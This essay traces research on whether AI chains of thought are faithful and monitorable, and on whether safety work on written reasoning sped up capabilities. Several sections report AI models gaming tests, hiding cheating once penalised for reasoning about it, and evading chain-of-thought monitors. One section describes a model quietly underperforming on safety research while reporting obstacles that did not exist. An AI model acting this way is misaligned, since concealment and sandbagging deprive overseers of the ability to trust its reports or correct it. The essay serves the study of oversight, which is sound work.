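Leaving out a hint and denying it are different failures. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) claims that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This has some merit, since Jacovi and Goldberg expected every explanation to leave things out. A model might notice a hint, check the hinted answer by a proper calculation, and write down only the calculation, which may be a true part of what happened. But if the hint determined the answer and the calculation did not affect it, an overseer who reads only the calculation misses the reason for the answer. A false denial is harder to excuse, because it leads an overseer who is looking for the hint to stop looking.

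Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes a 2025 study of leading open reasoning models, in which 30% to 60% of the reasoning steps had very little effect on the answers to mathematics questions. Those steps may still be correct, because long chains of thought contain a lot of checking, and checking a sum a second time doesn't usually change the answer. But an overseer can't assume that a particular sentence affected the answer.

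Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, compares chains of thought to mumbling to jog one's memory, where the words hardly matter. He thinks the text makes a model more likely to produce something that resembles a solution in its training data. His group replaced a model's correct reasoning with incorrect or irrelevant text and found that the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. His view would explain that result, but it is hard to reconcile with the algebra problems, where one changed number led the model to a different answer. Researchers on both sides told Quanta Magazine that findings from small open models may not apply to the newest commercial ones.

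### Ways in which a chain of thought can fail

Liu and colleagues sort the failures into three kinds and propose a test for each:

| Failure | What the model does | Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc reasoning | Settles on an answer before or early in its reasoning, then justifies it | Remove the reasoning | The answer stays about as likely |
| Encoded reasoning | Writes text that carries information in a private code | Reword the reasoning | The answer becomes less likely |
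| Internalised reasoning | Works out the answer in its internal values while it writes something else | Substitute reasoning about a different problem | The answer stays about as likely |

Their score for removing the reasoning compares *p*, the probability of the answer with the reasoning, and *q*, its probability without:

(log *p* − log *q*) / −(log *p* + log *q*)

If *p* is 90% and *q* is 10%, the score is about 0.91, so the model needed its reasoning. If both are 90%, the score is 0.

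To see whether the tests work, they trained a model with 7 billion weights to fail in each way. They gave it 5,000 examples for each of three kinds of puzzle, such as counting the business days between two dates. For encoded reasoning, they used a codebook to replace numbers and key terms in the examples. For internalised reasoning, the examples contained reasoning about an unrelated puzzle, followed by the right answer to the original one. For post-hoc reasoning, the prompt gave the answer and the model learned to write reasoning for it.

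Each test detected the failure it was designed for, although rewording detected the code less clearly as training went on. The result for post-hoc reasoning is the least impressive, because Liu and colleagues left the answer in the prompt when they removed the reasoning, so the model could simply repeat it. They point out that passing all three tests does not prove that a chain of thought is faithful, and that nobody has a sure way to know which models are healthy to begin with.

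A model can learn to reason without writing its reasoning down, though Lanham and colleagues found no sign of this in the model they tested. In 2024, Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman trained models that performed well with rows of dots in place of a chain of thought. Liu and colleagues note that researchers have so far demonstrated this only in models heavily trained for the purpose.

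### Reasoning can be useful without being faithful

A monitor can catch a bad action without knowing everything that produced it. Suppose an agent that files safety reports writes that it will copy last year's inspection results because nothing has changed, when it is really copying them because its training rewarded finishing quickly. The stated reason is unfaithful, but anyone who reads the sentence can stop the report. Text can also be faithful but useless for oversight, as when a model writes all its steps in a code that no one else can read.

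For this reason, researchers now often measure monitorability separately. Liu and colleagues describe a measure from OpenAI that multiplies the share of misbehaviour a monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 95% scores 0.855, and one that flags everything scores 0. OpenAI's researchers found that monitors that read the chain of thought can do far better than those that see only the actions.

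Monitorability is also much easier to measure than faithfulness. Researchers testing a monitor need to know only whether the agent misbehaved, which they can often arrange in advance, while a full test of faithfulness would require knowing what happened inside the network. Ye and Durrett used explanations in a similar way, to catch wrong answers. Jacovi and Goldberg had imagined an extreme case in which a tool supposedly highlights the words a model relied on, but actually highlights random words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this tool, even though its highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

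Their example also shows the danger of relying on usefulness alone. The tool helps only while its highlights happen to match the model's mistakes, and its users can't know when that will end. A monitor that depends on models' propensity to write about cheating has a similar weakness. It is scored on kinds of misbehaviour that researchers know how to set up, in models that mostly aren't trying to hide anything. The evidence that Lanham and colleagues' model *needed* to write its reasoning was fairly strong for algebra and almost absent for school science, so developers would have to test the model on the kinds of task they want to monitor.

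## Could reasoning stay readable under training and competition?

A model that relies on written reasoning today may rely on it less after more training. Competing developers keep training their models to perform better, so the reasoning has to stay readable through changes made for other reasons. Several people saw this problem in 2022, and much of what they predicted has been tested on later models.

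### Decisions that are easier to make than to explain

One commenter on Lanham's post pointed out that many decisions are easier to make than to justify. The commenter used the term "legibility penalty" for the performance a system loses when it must put its reasoning in a form people can follow.

An essay from the same year, about how people explain themselves to each other, used AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, to illustrate the problem. AlphaGo combines a tree search with a neural network. The search tries out sequences of moves, which a Go player can follow because each is a series of board positions. The network estimates how promising a position is, and that estimate draws on a huge number of earlier games that nobody could list as reasons. AlphaGo could therefore show people the moves it searched, but not the reasons behind the network's estimates, which were the most important part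 of its reasoning.

Programmers could have AlphaGo "explain" the network's judgment by searching for a few continuations that happen to support it. A beginner might find these convincing and still understand only superficially why the network rated the position highly. Programmers could also shift computing time from the network to the search, but AlphaGo would play worse. The essay expected that a grandmaster who had to choose the moves that were easiest to justify would also play worse.

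It advised people to say where an intuition comes from rather than make up reasons for it. For example, someone might say that their doubts about a plan come from meeting about a hundred people in similar situations, and that such doubts have proved right more than half the time. An overseer could likewise trust a network based on its record. But a record requires known results, which aren't available for Ought's long-term forecasts and policy questions.

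The commenter who named the penalty expected it to matter much less in mathematics and programming. A mathematician may find a proof through intuition that they can't put into words, but other people can still check the proof. A second commenter thought that adding readable parts, such as a chain of thought, could always slightly improve the best system of the day, but that a bigger end-to-end model would win in the long run. This commenter's one hope was that AI might be able to transform much of the economy by working only in legible fields, which the internet and remote work have made more common. It would then not need to explain how it does less legible tasks, such as controlling a fusion reactor.

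That was a good guess about where AI would succeed. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI says its recent models have shown transformative capabilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. But "legible" here covers both checkable results and readable reasoning, and a field can have the first without the second. For example, software can test a program without anyone understanding how the model came up with it. Checkable results also make it easy to train a model on results alone, which could make its reasoning less readable.

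### Two attractors

Ought described the competition between readable and opaque systems as a race between two attractors, meaning states that systems tend to move towards and stay in. End-to-end training is an attractor because it can almost always improve a system on any one measure. Suppose a program has one network that picks relevant paragraphs and another that answers questions from them, and a developer trains both to raise users' ratings. The first network may learn to pick paragraphs that lead to confident answers, which raises the ratings. But a developer who reads the program's trace will still think the network picked those paragraphs for their relevance.

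Ought thought that process-based systems could be an attractor too, if they protected their own design:

1. One part of the system suggests an action and gives reasons for it.
2. The suggestion might be to change some weights because this improves the final results, even though it makes the parts harder to interpret.
3. Another part checks the suggestion for errors before the system acts on it.
4. That part rejects the suggestion, because every part must keep a role that makes sense independently of the overall goal.

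Ought admitted that this made the process-based attractor look much narrower than the other. The mechanism protects only individual systems, and it depends on a fairly clear line between parts that have their own role and parts that don't. In the example above, the first network would still mostly judge relevance after one small adjustment, but it might not after a hundred, and it is hard to say which of those adjustments the system should have rejected.

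A reader of Ought's post asked why a system's maintainers would give it such a rule, since they would be under strong pressure to optimise for the final result. Someone replied that a system trained only on results may fail in conditions unlike its training, which would worry maintainers even if they ignored the risk of catastrophe. Maintainers therefore have a reason to want reliability, but they can also pursue it with more varied training and more tests, neither of which requires the parts to keep their meaning.

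The first reader thought that process-based systems were more likely to win by being cheaper. A company that builds robot arms could train one network to turn camera images directly into movements, or it could connect a general vision network to a general movement network. The second option is probably cheaper because many products can share the cost of training each network. Companies did come to share trained models in this way, but they usually share an entire language model, which is the most opaque part of the system.

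In 2022, the research lab Ought believed process-based systems were ahead of outcome-based ones, because most software used little machine learning, and only for small steps. But it also observed that DeepMind and OpenAI had better tools for training on results than for collecting feedback on steps, and that both companies tended to train on results even where this worked worse.

Ought had expected an early accident to turn developers towards supervising process, and the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was such an accident. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published four months later, describes training the company's most advanced models without live internet access, monitoring them in most settings and requiring a safety review at each stage. These changes are substantial, but they put protections around an opaque model instead of replacing it with parts that people understand.

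### Rewarding right answers

A commenter on Lanham's post predicted that training a model to reach correct conclusions would make its reasoning drift from human language. The reward doesn't depend on whether anyone can read the steps, so training favours text that packs more information into each token than human writing does. It may also favour ways to express things people rarely put into words, such as vague correlations.

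Developers can discourage this by subtracting a penalty from the reward:

reward = (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one) − β × *D*

Here *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(*p*/*q*) over the tokens the model writes, where *p* is the probability the model gave a token and *q* is that token's probability in ordinary human text. The number β sets the size of the penalty. If a model uses an odd word half the time where a person would use it 1% of the time, each use contributes log 50, or about 3.9, to the average. The commenter objected that such a penalty encourages only the *appearance* of human reasoning.

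Developers soon began training reasoning models at large scale to produce right answers. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that in mid-2023 his team saw the first results that convinced them this would scale.

The reasoning text did drift from ordinary English in at least one of these models. *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* quotes what OpenAI's o3 wrote while deciding to lie about scientific data, including "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". In o3's vocabulary, "watchers" apparently means human overseers and "fudge" means sabotage, but other words seem to change meaning with context.

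The essay compares this with the history of English. Speakers shorten and blur words to save effort, but changes that would stop listeners from understanding don't last. Even with that constraint, English changed so much in about a thousand years that modern speakers can't read Old English. A chain of thought lacks this constraint because training rewards it whether or not anyone can follow it.

This explains o3 but not OpenAI's later models. According to the same essay, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 reasoned in progressively clearer language, which suggests that OpenAI deliberately corrected the problem. Anthropic's and Google's models mostly kept to plain English, while DeepSeek's sometimes switched to Chinese mid-proof. So there was pressure towards drift, but developers could resist it. If they did so by rewarding readable text directly, the commenter's objection applies, because clearer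 text does not necessarily reflect a model's reasoning more faithfully.

### Penalising bad reasoning

Lanham had warned that training a model to reason acceptably might teach it to hide its reasoning. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in 2025, in a study that *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* describes. Their model sometimes cheated on coding tasks by making them look finished when they weren't. For the most common kinds of cheating, a monitor that read only the code caught about 60% of cases, and one that also read the chain of thought caught 95%. When the researchers penalised the model for reasoning about cheating, it learned to write innocent-sounding reasoning and kept cheating.

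A simplified calculation with these two rates shows why. Suppose cheating always makes the task look finished, and the model loses its reward whenever the monitor catches it. A model that cheats openly then keeps its reward 5% of the time. If it writes innocent reasoning, the monitor can judge only the code, and the model keeps its reward 40% of the time. Honest work is rewarded whenever it succeeds, so it is rewarded more often than concealed cheating on a task the model can do 70% of the time, but only half as often on one it can do 20% of the time. The pressure to conceal is therefore greatest on tasks that are still too hard for the model. Real training reinforces only what the model happens to try, so the model might not find the most rewarded strategy, but in Baker and colleagues' experiment it did learn to conceal its cheating.

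This reversed the safety case for supervising steps. Ought had wanted developers to train on the process so that systems would not learn to game the outcome. In a later online discussion, one participant recalled that many people at OpenAI had wanted to reward *outcomes* for safety reasons, because that puts no direct pressure on the chain of thought. Each position is reasonable for the kind of system it concerns. In Ought's programs, the next call may receive only the written step, so a step that looks good but leaves out the real work tends to spoil the answer. In a single chain of thought, however, the model can write acceptable sentences and base its answer on something else.

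Even a company that wants to keep the chain of thought out of grading may fail. OpenAI discovered that the language models grading attempts could read the chains of thought during some of its training. Anthropic had a similar accident, which exposed the chains of thought of three models in 8% of training episodes. OpenAI argued that its mistake had not damaged monitorability, and a reviewer who had discussed the evidence with staff at OpenAI and Redwood Research mostly agreed with its analysis.

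Reasoning also comes under less direct pressure. Filtering already selects slightly for models that don't write down bad reasoning, and the essay on o3's language points out that changing the training data in response to what a model writes does the same. Training a model to give harmless answers can also change how it reasons, because the same weights produce both. The essay suggests using separate models for the reasoning and the answer, which would help only with the shared weights.

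### Astra and control over the chain of thought

In March 2026 there seemed to be good evidence that models could not easily disguise their reasoning. Researchers at OpenAI and several universities measured controllability, or how often a model can change its chain of thought when told to. For example, they asked models to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in their reasoning. A model that can't do this is unlikely to be able to hide a plan in its reasoning.

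The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that models' success rates at controlling their reasoning ranged from 0.1% for DeepSeek R1 to 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with most below 10%. GPT-5.2, told not to write "XOR", used the word several times, noted its mistake, and then used it four more times. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers reduced this control by more than a factor of ten, so such training seemed, if anything, to make the reasoning harder for a model to manipulate.

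Six months later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. When OpenAI told it to modify chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it succeeded 60.9% of the time, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. On the same test, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 16.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. In some simulated attacks at the highest reasoning settings, Astra wrote no reasoning and only issued commands to its tools.

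OpenAI said that monitorability had decreased. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without detection, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI said it had seen no evidence of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, another possible form of evasion.

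OpenAI stressed that these findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was better aligned overall than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. That is encouraging if the flags were based on the model's actions, but if they were based partly on its chain of thought, some of the drop could have occurred because Astra wrote fewer things that a monitor would flag.

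A later finding did not depend on instructions to evade. thezvi, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, quotes an OpenAI report about researchers who noticed Astra abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that didn't exist on safety and alignment tasks. OpenAI then gave Astra matched coding tasks with different descriptions. It completed about 16% of the hidden requirements when the work was described as improving capabilities and about 10% when it was described as safety research.

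In most of the original sessions, the chain of thought contained no obvious decision to do worse, and the monitors did not flag misalignment. Marcus Williams said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He thought the model might find such tasks dubious but not want to refuse them openly. That would be less alarming than deliberate sabotage, but either way, a monitor reading the chain of thought would usually have missed the problem.

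The decline continued with the next public version, GPT-6.2 Astra. It evaded chain-of-thought monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests, according to the OpenAI system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Monitors could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape when they saw both the reasoning and the actions.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), OpenAI researchers used two indirect measures of monitorability: how well a model performs without a chain of thought, and how well it can control the one it writes. Models that had become better at predicting text during pretraining could do more without a chain of thought, and some architectural changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase models' control over their chains of thought. The researchers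 concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

The finding about reinforcement learning is hard to reconcile with the one from March, and it suggests that a reassuring result for one generation of models may not hold for the next. Both measures are imperfect. According to Inc. Russia, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors in some of the tests. The finding about basic training is more worrying for the argument that models *have* to write out their reasoning, because a better predictor needs fewer written steps for the same task, so its reasoning can become opaque without anyone intending it.

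### Who pays for readable reasoning?

There is now a fairly concrete example of the legibility penalty. Inc. Russia also describes earlier OpenAI research in which a smaller model with a long chain of thought could sometimes match a larger one that wrote less. The smaller model was easier to monitor but needed more computing power to reach the same result. A company that answers millions of requests would pay for that extra computing on each one, and its customers would wait longer.

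A company can also avoid written steps by changing the architecture. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which send their internal values through the same layers several times before writing a token. Four loops (an invented number) would increase the opaque serial depth of the 100-layer network described earlier from 8,600 to about 34,000 without adding weights.

Several safety experts told Fortune that they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. They expected other companies to copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could follow the models' reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and urged him to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

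Ought's reader had raised the same objection four years earlier, but here it applies to a whole industry. A developer has less reason to keep a rule that protects readable reasoning if its competitors gain by dropping theirs. Ought had hoped that norms and laws might favor readable reasoning. The European Union has moved somewhat in that direction. Its code of practice requires developers to report on monitorability to its AI Office, according to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026).

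Pachocki has warned against a race that leaves AI systems impossible to monitor. He proposed that companies agree on limits, based partly on how well their models predict text, and not cross them until they reach a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. According to Free Press Journal, his example of such a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. He expects AI to help with that research, but probably not fast enough to keep pace with possible improvements in basic training.

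## Did this work speed up AI capabilities?

Pachocki proposed his limits because AI systems may improve faster than people learn to monitor them. Some safety researchers worried that their own work could make this worse. When a model writes out its steps, an overseer has something to read, but the model also gets better at the task. Chain-of-thought prompting more than tripled PaLM's score on school word problems. Anyone who publishes such a method to improve oversight also gives it to people who only want a stronger model. Researchers call it a capability externality when work meant to make AI systems safer also makes them more capable.

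Speeding up AI capabilities would do harm by leaving less time to learn how to oversee dangerous systems. Suppose those systems are six years away and researchers need five years to learn how to oversee them (both figures are invented). If a published technique brings the systems two years closer, the researchers will finish a year too late, unless the technique also saves them a year of work. But a safety group is to blame for this only if step-by-step reasoning made AI more capable and the group's work made the technique arrive sooner.

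### MIRI tried it in private

Nate Soares thought the Visible Thoughts Project might well make models more capable. He expected their stories to be more coherent, sustain tension better and contain fewer contradictions about the imaginary world. MIRI's policy for projects like this was to try them privately first and go public only if the benefits for alignment outweighed the likely boost to capabilities.

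Soares gave three reasons for announcing the project that November: the private attempt in mid-2021 had gone too slowly, other people were publishing related work, and the likely gains in capability were fairly modest.

That last reason is a little at odds with Soares's statement that the method would have to work well beyond text adventures to play any part in aligning advanced AI. If it did, it would probably improve capabilities beyond text adventures too. The risk was modest mainly because the project was likely to stay small, and it did. MIRI's shutdown notices mention no trained model, so any effect on capabilities must have come from spreading the idea.

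### Ought wanted to advance some capabilities

Ought wanted AI to improve at forecasting, policy and research relative to tasks with quick feedback. It expected AI's raw abilities to grow in any case, and wanted to direct that growth towards good reasoning. In a public question-and-answer session (*AMA*) in August 2022, the team said it hoped others would adopt its approach "because it's in their self-interest, not because it's safe". They would do so only if the approach performed well, so Ought was counting on some gain in capability.

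One participant objected that high-quality reasoning is about the most general problem-solving ability there is, and asked whether people might use it to plan military robots. Ought replied that every tool has some use outside its main purpose, but is unlikely to be as useful there as a tool made for the job. Ought also said it could monitor and restrict how people used Elicit.

Someone else asked whether Elicit would make careless companies, armies and governments more competent. Andreas Stuhlmüller replied that he *wanted* less careful people to use it, because they would then notice more unintended consequences (*All of stuhlmueller's Comments + Replies*, a collection of his forum comments). The questioner was still uneasy, because important actors seldom do enough even about risks they can predict fairly well, such as pandemics. Stuhlmüller said Ought would study Elicit's effects and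 adjust its plans if the harms outweighed the benefits.

The most direct question in the AMA was whether speeding up technology is good at all, and whether Ought believed Elicit would not meaningfully speed up research towards AGI. It seems to have gone unanswered. Under Ought's post on supervising process, a reader asked what the lab thought of Eliezer Yudkowsky's call to stop publishing all capabilities research. One person, who did not claim to speak for Ought, replied that the call was too absolute, but that people should treat such research as harmful unless there is a good reason for it.

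Ought's defence depends on being able to direct progress towards particular tasks, which has been hard with written reasoning. Ought had wanted to favour tasks with slow feedback, but written reasoning brought its clearest gains in mathematics, where answers are quick to check. Although Ought's own programs did not cause this, a general method for better reasoning is useful for many tasks its supporters never had in mind.

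### Conjecture's rules on secrecy

Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) is much stricter. Conjecture, an AI safety company, was sure some of its alignment research would reveal ways to make AI more capable. It called such insights infohazards, meaning information that brings AGI closer.

Staff had to mark every project as secret, private or public. Any new project that could conceivably advance capabilities started out secret, and only people on a written list could know about it. A private project could become public only if everyone working on it and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agreed. Anyone, including senior leaders, who leaked a secret on purpose would lose their job.

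Conjecture kept the lists short because secrets are more likely to leak when more people know them. If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do is only 21%. Even at 99% each, it is 74%.

Conjecture's five examples of infohazards all concern ways to train networks faster, and chain-of-thought prompting involves no training. But its rule for new projects was broad enough to cover a discovery that models solve three times as many problems when they write out their steps. One example is letting outsiders know that Conjecture is interested in a training technique others have already published, because this draws attention to the technique. By that logic, safety researchers should have been wary of promoting chain-of-thought prompting even after Google published it.

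Secrecy has drawbacks for safety too, as Conjecture acknowledged. It thought that nearly all ideas were "brain food" for other researchers and that their value came from being shared. For example, Lanham posted her proposal five days after Conjecture published its policy, and Ought, Wentworth and others quickly pointed out weaknesses and suggested improvements. In 2023, a safety researcher observed that language-model agents had taken many people in alignment by surprise, and warned that withholding ideas might cause more such surprises while capabilities researchers kept talking to each other.

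### Christiano's case for sharing

In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), Paul Christiano argued for much more openness. He wrote it at the request of ARC Evals (later METR), which was testing whether language-model agents might become dangerous. He wanted the team to publish its tasks, its results and detailed descriptions of what agents could and couldn't do, even if this revealed small improvements in how to build them.

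His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing information about capabilities are 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from speeding up AI. Developers who underestimate a model take too few precautions, and governments respond largely to the dangerous capabilities they know about. But the people most eager to build stronger AI already have a good sense of what models can do. They are also pushing so hard that shortages of computing power and trained staff slow them down, so making more people enthusiastic speeds up progress less and less.

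One of Christiano's two further arguments about agents in particular was that readable systems could replace opaque ones. If a developer can reach a given level of ability by connecting weaker models through steps that people understand, nobody needs a single stronger model that might be able to deceive them.

The other was about overhang, the gap between what existing models do and what they could do with better software around them. If people neglect agents now, a small investment later could produce a sudden jump. Christiano guessed that speeding up AI by one day now through better agents would give back about half a day later, because someone would already have made the easy improvements. A later day is also worth more, since researchers can study powerful systems directly and governments are paying attention. If *r* days come back and each is worth *v* times as much as a day now, the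 net gain, measured in days at today's value, is

*r* × *v* − 1

With *r* at one half and *v* at 2, Christiano's rough guess for technical research, the result is zero. If *v* is 4 and *r* is still one half, speeding up agents gains a day. If *r* is 0.1 and *v* is 2, it loses 0.8 of a day. Christiano was sympathetic to values of *r* from 0 to 0.9, so faster progress on agents could be good or bad under his figures. He tentatively guessed that it was good, but would have hesitated to speed up that progress on purpose.

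None of these numbers comes from measurements. One reader objected that investing in agents now also teaches people how to connect more powerful models later, so less time may be regained later than he thought. Another pointed out that the argument assumes the next jump in capabilities won't be fatal, since a fatal jump would leave no later time to gain.

Governments later wanted the kind of information Christiano hoped to publish. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy notes that the 2024 AI Seoul Summit established a network of AI safety institutes that committed to sharing information about capability evaluations. It also warns that these evaluations are not on track to play the role people expect of them.

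### Would readable agents displace opaque ones?

One reader agreed with Christiano that sharing information was good overall, but disagreed with him about agents. The reader expected developers to build them mainly through more end-to-end training in complicated environments, which would produce nothing easy to audit. The reader also expected chains of thought to become less faithful as models improved.

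Christiano replied that models were clearly getting better by imitating the steps of human thinking and combining them. He offered to bet that models would benefit increasingly from using a chain of thought instead of giving an immediate answer, and from using tools instead of a chain of thought alone. He guessed that end-to-end training would make at most a marginal difference to performance, probably less than training on human ratings had.

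Developers later did what the reader had predicted, and OpenAI got its first convincing results in mid-2023, around the time Christiano's post appeared. Christiano was right that chains of thought would stay important, since the most capable models still reason in text by default. But readable reasoning did not replace end-to-end training, which developers used to improve the reasoning. In some models, the text then became harder to read or trust.

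An advance in written reasoning can permanently improve language models' performance, but it helps oversight only as long as developers keep the text readable and faithful to how the model reaches its answers.

Christiano also expected people to learn more from studying systems close to the dangerous ones, and there is good evidence for this. OpenAI's experiment on penalising a model for reasoning about cheating needed a model that reasoned in text and was capable enough to cheat. The experiment confirmed something that Lanham suspected in 2022 but could not confirm then.

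### Who found what, and when?

The idea of having a model reason in text is older than the models that made it useful. *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* points to a post of early 2015 in which Christiano had described something very like today's language-model agents. In 2016 he discussed a method in which models solve harder problems through chains of thought and by splitting up tasks. This is how the main steps look in order:

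| Date | Who | What they did | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2016 | Christiano | Described systems that reason in text and split up tasks | Safety |
| By 2017 | Other machine-learning researchers | Trained models to write out solutions to word problems | Performance |
| July 2020 | Users of GPT-3 and AI Dungeon | Got correct sums by talking a character through the steps | Experiment and play |
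| 29 November 2021 | MIRI | Announced the Visible Thoughts Project | Safety |
| 30 November 2021 | Nye and colleagues | Released the scratchpad paper | Performance |
| 28 January 2022 | Wei and colleagues | Released the chain-of-thought paper | Performance |
| April to September 2022 | Ought and Lanham | Published proposals and tools for overseeing written reasoning | Safety |
| Mid-2023 | OpenAI | Saw that training on right answers would scale | Performance |

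The scratchpad paper came out a day after MIRI's announcement, so it can't have been a response. Wei and colleagues released their paper 60 days after the announcement, which would have left very little time to conceive the idea, test it on several families of large models and write it up. Scratchpads are also a much closer forerunner of their work than the announcement is. Lanham and Ought published their proposals in 2022, after Google's researchers had released the technique.

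Christiano's recollection supports the same conclusion. He wrote that chain of thought appeared several times independently within two months of GPT-3's release, and that people at OpenAI had discussed it before they trained GPT-3. He thought it was slow to spread because few people had access to the model and the method didn't yet work very well. The July 2020 experiments support his account of what happened after the release.

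His statement about OpenAI is harder to check. He makes it once, in a post whose argument it supports, and doesn't name the people involved. Christiano worked at OpenAI at the time, so safety researchers may well have taken part in those discussions. Some of the hobbyists had also picked up safety ideas, including the one who borrowed Christiano's word "amplify".

### What would have happened without the safety groups?

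Step-by-step reasoning certainly made AI more capable. Prompting experiments in 2022 showed large gains, and since 2024 the leading developers have trained their best models to reason at length before they answer.

But the projects at MIRI and Ought, and Lanham's proposal, probably did little to bring this about. Without them, Google would almost certainly have published the same two papers, and OpenAI would have had the same commercial reasons to train models on right answers. It is harder to say how the field would have developed without Christiano's earlier writing or the safety researchers inside the big companies. But people who were just playing with GPT-3 found the basic trick within a couple of months of its release, so any delay would probably have been short.

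Supervising individual reasoning steps is a better candidate for safety work that sped up AI capabilities. Ought promoted it for safety, and OpenAI's 2023 experiment then showed that it could improve a model's mathematics. Its effect on later models seems to have been limited, however, because developers usually train reasoning models on final results.

If these methods would have appeared anyway, safety researchers did little harm by publishing them, but they also deserve little credit for making AI systems more readable. Christiano accepted this for agents, and called speeding up their development a very inefficient way to improve safety because capabilities researchers were already looking for the same improvements.

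One reader of his post suggested judging each project by what people would have tried without it. Testing an agent that somebody is about to build anyway speeds up capabilities very little, but building a better agent than anyone else would have tried is harder to defend. By this standard, Lanham's work on measuring faithfulness was a good use of a safety researcher's time, because it gave overseers tests that companies had less commercial reason to develop and did not make the models better at their tasks.
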